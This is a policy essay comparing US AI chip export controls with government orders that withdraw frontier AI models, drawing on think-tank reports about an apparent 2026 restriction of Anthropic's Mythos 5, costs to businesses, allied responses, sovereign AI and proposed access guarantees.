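Under both kinds of control, wrongly refusing access is easier to correct than wrongly granting it. If BIS wrongly blocks a chip sale, it can approve the sale next month, but if it wrongly approves one, the buyer may keep the chip until it is obsolete. An AI provider can restore a wrongly closed account in minutes, but it cannot take back an attack that its model has written. Where the harm could be very large, this is a reason to be strict at first and to review refusals quickly.

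Lifting either control does not fully undo its effects once customers have made other plans. Fable 5 became available again the day after Commerce lifted its restrictions, but a hospital that had already moved to another supplier had little reason to return. Similarly, if China builds a chip factory because of the export controls, the factory would remain even if Washington lifted them.

### Who has to be watched

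Chip controls begin with the few companies that design or manufacture advanced chips. The number of parties involved grows at each later step, from dealers to data centres to tenants. Vetting begins with even fewer providers but may have to cover hundreds of thousands of their customers.

The Atlantic Council recommends treating a company's subsidiaries, resellers and investors as one group, so that officials do not have to deal with each new firm separately. It also recommends tracking the people behind restricted companies, because founders and staff of spyware firms routinely reappear at new ones. This would make shell companies less useful, but officials would need a way to clear someone whose only link to a restricted company was having once worked there.

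Violations of chip controls leave physical evidence. A missing chip has a serial number, a purchase record and an empty place in a rack, and inspectors can look for it years later. But evidence that a chip is present does not show who used it. HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* reports that the cloud company Megaspeed had its shipments checked on site in June 2025, with American involvement, yet questions about its customers continued through 2026. Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

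*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates verification methods by how much access they need. The least intrusive use public information or reports that companies already file, while the most intrusive require site visits or sensitive business data. The paper considers three kinds of opponent: well-funded buyers linked to a state, companies that hide behind intermediaries, and brokers that exist mainly to supply forbidden customers. Shipping records might be enough to expose a careless broker, but finding a state-linked tenant in an otherwise honest data centre will probably require the names of the data centre's customers, the information honest companies least want to share.

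Misuse of a hosted model leaves better evidence of what the user did, because the provider can read the conversation. But the provider may delete the conversation after a month, and nobody else can check it without the provider's help. Woodward and Rogoyski describe research by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who distinguish between a state's power to cut others off from a network and its power to watch the traffic passing through it. When a provider bars a suspicious user, it can no longer monitor them. Barring is usually right when the user is about to cause harm, but barring whole countries also loses information about people who were no threat. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) similarly argues that restricting open models without other safeguards is likely to push users towards places that are harder to monitor and govern.

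### As technology improves

Both controls wear out, for different reasons. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months. If that continues, a limit of 758 H100s will after *m* months allow as much useful training as this many H100s do today:

758 × 2^(*m*/8)

After two years, that is about 6,000 H100s. Training a model like GPT-5 on the permitted chips would take about ten months instead of nearly seven years. The trend may not hold, but even half that rate of improvement would greatly weaken a fixed threshold within a few years.

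CSIS makes a seemingly opposite complaint about the Diffusion Rule, that its caps would have become stricter over time. The basic allowance for a middle-tier country was about 50,000 H100s, equivalent to only 22,000 of the newer B200s or 13,000 GB300s. Both points are right, because a cap can preserve a lead even if it doesn't deny any particular ability for long.

Governments can lower a threshold as methods improve. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests regular expert reviews, using tests to show when developers can match earlier performance with less compute. It notes that the European Commission can already update the AI Act's threshold without a full vote of Parliament. But each reduction also brings more companies under the rule, including many that pose no danger.

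Vetting customers becomes less useful as open-weight models catch up with the restricted model, but a provider can make it useful again by restricting its next model. If open-weight models caught up completely, vetting would inconvenience honest customers without protecting anyone.

### Who pays

Chipmakers lose sales under export controls, but US rules account for only part of the loss. Chinese companies ordered two million H200s, worth about $54 billion. The American cap would have allowed about $24 billion worth, so US rules ruled out up to $30 billion of the orders. Beijing blocked most of the rest. Nvidia could presumably use some of the same manufacturing capacity to supply other customers, which would reduce the loss.

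American cloud companies can lose too. CSIS says Oracle had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which would probably have put it over the Diffusion Rule's limit for a single middle-tier country. Nvidia and Oracle both had a great deal of money at stake, and according to Just Security's *The Future of the AI Diffusion Framework*, they called the rule the most destructive ever to hit the American technology industry.

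The November rule puts more of the burden on foreign competitors. CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* quotes Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies, who expects delays of months for new projects with Chinese links. He says lenders will hold back money when a data centre's operator cannot tell them when its chips will arrive. Telecommunications companies, research institutes and national AI projects that want their own chips will also need licences, while customers of an American cloud company will be less affected.

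The damage to Malaysia as a whole looks modest. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* cites an estimate by the bank CIMB that the restrictions could reduce economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points. That is CIMB's worst case, in which data centres suffer six months of disruption and a quarter of the capacity under construction is postponed. By comparison, the economy grew by 5.5 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. But a local operator that has borrowed to build a data centre could still go bankrupt if it stands empty.

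When a government withdraws a model, the provider loses revenue and its customers lose a tool they may have built into their work. Woodward and Rogoyski report that some businesses had to stop mid-task in June, including those that used Anthropic's models through large cloud platforms. CEPA's *Mythos danger false alarm* says that European and Asian customers are now looking for steadier suppliers, though it is unclear how many have left.

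The order also harms defenders, though less visibly, because they obey it while attackers can keep using open models or stolen accounts. R Street Institute's *The Fable fiasco* quotes a security researcher who called the June decision "an own goal". Eighteen days without Mythos 5 probably mattered little to a team with a long list of unpatched flaws, but it could have mattered a great deal to a team responding to an attack.

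### How other governments responded

European governments have objected to both kinds of control. Just Security reports that the European Union complained when the Diffusion Rule left many member states out of the favoured group, and that Israel was unhappy with its place. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, President Emmanuel Macron of France warned after the June order that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. RUSI reports that company leaders and governments met at the G7 summit soon afterwards without discussing the order.

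IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* disputes that Washington was using a "kill switch" against Europe. It argues that officials were probably trying to deal with a safety problem and used export law because it was the only tool available. Americans lost access too. This is a fair account of what officials probably intended, but it will not much reassure a European hospital, which lost access whatever the reason.

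Southeast Asian governments have mostly cooperated with the chip rules. Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, quotes a government statement that Singapore does not condone companies using the country to evade other countries' laws. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to help American officials check how local data centres use their chips, and Singapore and the United States agreed to work out "continued trusted access" to US technology. Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said, "We will comply".

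Gulf states have bargained for American chips. The Emirati technology company G42 sold its stakes in Chinese firms and removed Huawei equipment to get them, according to Just Security. Woodward and Rogoyski say the United Arab Emirates later accepted American export conditions and limits on its work with China in return for a partnership on a very large AI campus.

Governments that need chips have tended to accept conditions, whereas losing access to a model led to more talk of independence. This is partly because governments have better alternatives to American models than to American chips. A ministry can download an open model in an afternoon, but Chinese factories have struggled to supply even their own country with advanced chips. If Chinese chips become good and plentiful, Washington will find it harder to impose conditions.

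### Sovereign AI, planned and paid for

"Sovereign AI" usually means that a country controls the models, data or data centres it depends on. Figures collected by Woodward and Rogoyski show that some of the largest sums are still targets.

| Government | Announced or planned | Invested or in operation |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Five-gigawatt AI campus | Reportedly $148 billion invested at home and abroad since early 2024; Falcon models |
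| Saudi Arabia | Over $100 billion for 2,200 megawatts of data centres | Arabic-language models |
| European Union | €200 billion target; four or five sites with about 100,000 chips each | Shared public supercomputers |
| United Kingdom | £2 billion commitment to expand public computing; £750 million supercomputer by 2030 | Isambard-AI supercomputer; £500 million investment scheme opened in April 2026 |

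Most of these programmes began before June 2026, so the order against Anthropic cannot have caused them, though it gave their supporters a good example. RUSI reports that a group including BAE Systems and Thales UK plans a "fully sovereign frontier AI model" for Britain. This would be hard to build on Britain's current hardware, because its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about five megawatts, while a cluster for training leading models needs 130 to 180.

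A country with its own AI hardware can still depend on other countries. CNAS found that about 70 per cent of sovereign AI projects have a foreign partner, and that four-fifths of those partners are American. The European sites would also have to import their chips. A country that switches from American models to open ones may therefore become more exposed to chip controls, at least when it next needs to expand its hardware.

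In August, Woodward and Rogoyski advised most countries not to try to train leading models. They recommended that governments instead spend tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars on domestic data centres that can run an open or licensed model for essential services. They also said each organisation should have at least two suppliers, test its fallback regularly, and store a copy of the weights, because another government could block downloads too.

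Stored weights are useless without enough chips to run them. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 chips for Kimi K3. These would cost about $1.7 million at the price Chinese companies agreed to pay for H200s, excluding servers, power and staff. A wealthy hospital group could afford that, but a locally owned group in Malaysia would also need an American licence to buy the chips. Stored weights would therefore protect it from one US control only if it got a licence under another.

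### Guaranteed access for allies

The same paper proposes that governments negotiate guarantees of access to leading models, like those they seek for energy and defence supplies. A guarantee would have four parts:

1. Published criteria for restricting a model.
2. Consultation with allied governments before a restriction takes effect.
3. Exemptions for allies.
4. Remedies if the supplier country breaks its promise.

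The authors also want providers to keep serving national cybersecurity agencies, operators of critical systems and people responding to attacks when everyone else loses access.

The history of satellite navigation suggests why promises of access may not be enough. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and then kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States. A written guarantee of access to AI would be more believable if breaking it had consequences, such as compensation or a right to buy a replacement.

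An exemption for named defenders seems the easiest part to arrange. Commerce made a list of exempt defenders for Mythos 5 two weeks after the June order, but included only American institutions. Commerce could agree on a list with allies in advance and update it every few months. Anthropic already knew which organisations were in Project Glasswing, although it could not sort its customers by nationality in 90 minutes.

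Consultation is harder, because a serious bypass might not leave time for a meeting. The guarantee could let officials act first and require them to brief allies within a day. Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that June may have been an exception and that AI's hacking ability may level off. Even so, a list of exempt hospitals and power companies would be worth having, because it would take little effort to make.

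### Rules, letters and company criteria

Published rules let companies know what a government expects before they act. The November chip rule is fairer than the June letter by that test, although it took effect before anyone could comment and BIS says some of the rentals were already illegal. Chip policy also changes under pressure. According to Lawfare, President Trump reversed course on chip controls after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive.

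Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the legal framework for the June order plausible but calls the letter "standardless". He thinks Congress should write standards if Washington is going to switch models on and off. CFR's *Myths, fables and hard truths about AI governance* attributes the problem to the lack of a comprehensive federal AI law, which leaves officials to stretch laws written for other purposes.

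The European Union's arrangement is more open. RUSI notes that the AI Act publicly sets out when the EU's AI Office may demand documents or test a model, and allows the office to bring in outside experts. Companies can prepare for such a request and dispute whether it is lawful. They are still reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is also their regulator.

Rights of appeal are weak for both chips and models. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's decisions from the usual law on court review of agencies, although companies can still argue that BIS exceeded its powers. A customer rejected by an AI provider has even less recourse, because the provider interprets its own criteria and need not offer an independent appeal. If a company needs many restricted tools, one provider could refuse it and another accept it on the same evidence.

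Trusted status can also become a commercial privilege. RUSI points out that early access for the government may help a developer win public contracts and keep competitors out. The same can happen with chips, because a customer in a hurry will choose an American-owned data centre in Malaysia that does not have to wait for a licence.

Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that officials could also use access restrictions as political leverage over companies. The risk would grow if the government owned shares in those companies, which RUSI says Trump has favoured. Officials might then decide whether rivals of a company the government part-owned could release a model. At a minimum, the people who make that decision should have no role in managing the shares.

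### The case for secrecy

Officials sometimes have good reasons not to explain themselves. Publishing the details of a bypass would show attackers how to use it before the provider fixed it. Announcing a chip rule months in advance would give buyers time to stockpile.

Intelligence is even harder to disclose. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US government just set an AI export precedent* mentions a single-source report that officials acted in June partly because they feared a China-linked group had used Mythos. If so, the group might have learned from a public explanation that it had been noticed, and how.

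But secrecy prevents outsiders from settling even basic disagreements. Rozenshtein recounts that Sacks, the White House adviser, said Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, while Anthropic played down the bypass. Customers could not tell who was right about the danger.

Secrecy is mostly needed for particular evidence, and sometimes only briefly. Once Anthropic had blocked the bypass, publishing a general account of what the bypass could do would have been much less risky. Criteria, deadlines and routes of appeal rarely need to be secret. When evidence must stay classified, the US government could show it to allied cybersecurity agencies, which routinely handle secret information and could tell hospitals and power companies whether to prepare for a long interruption.
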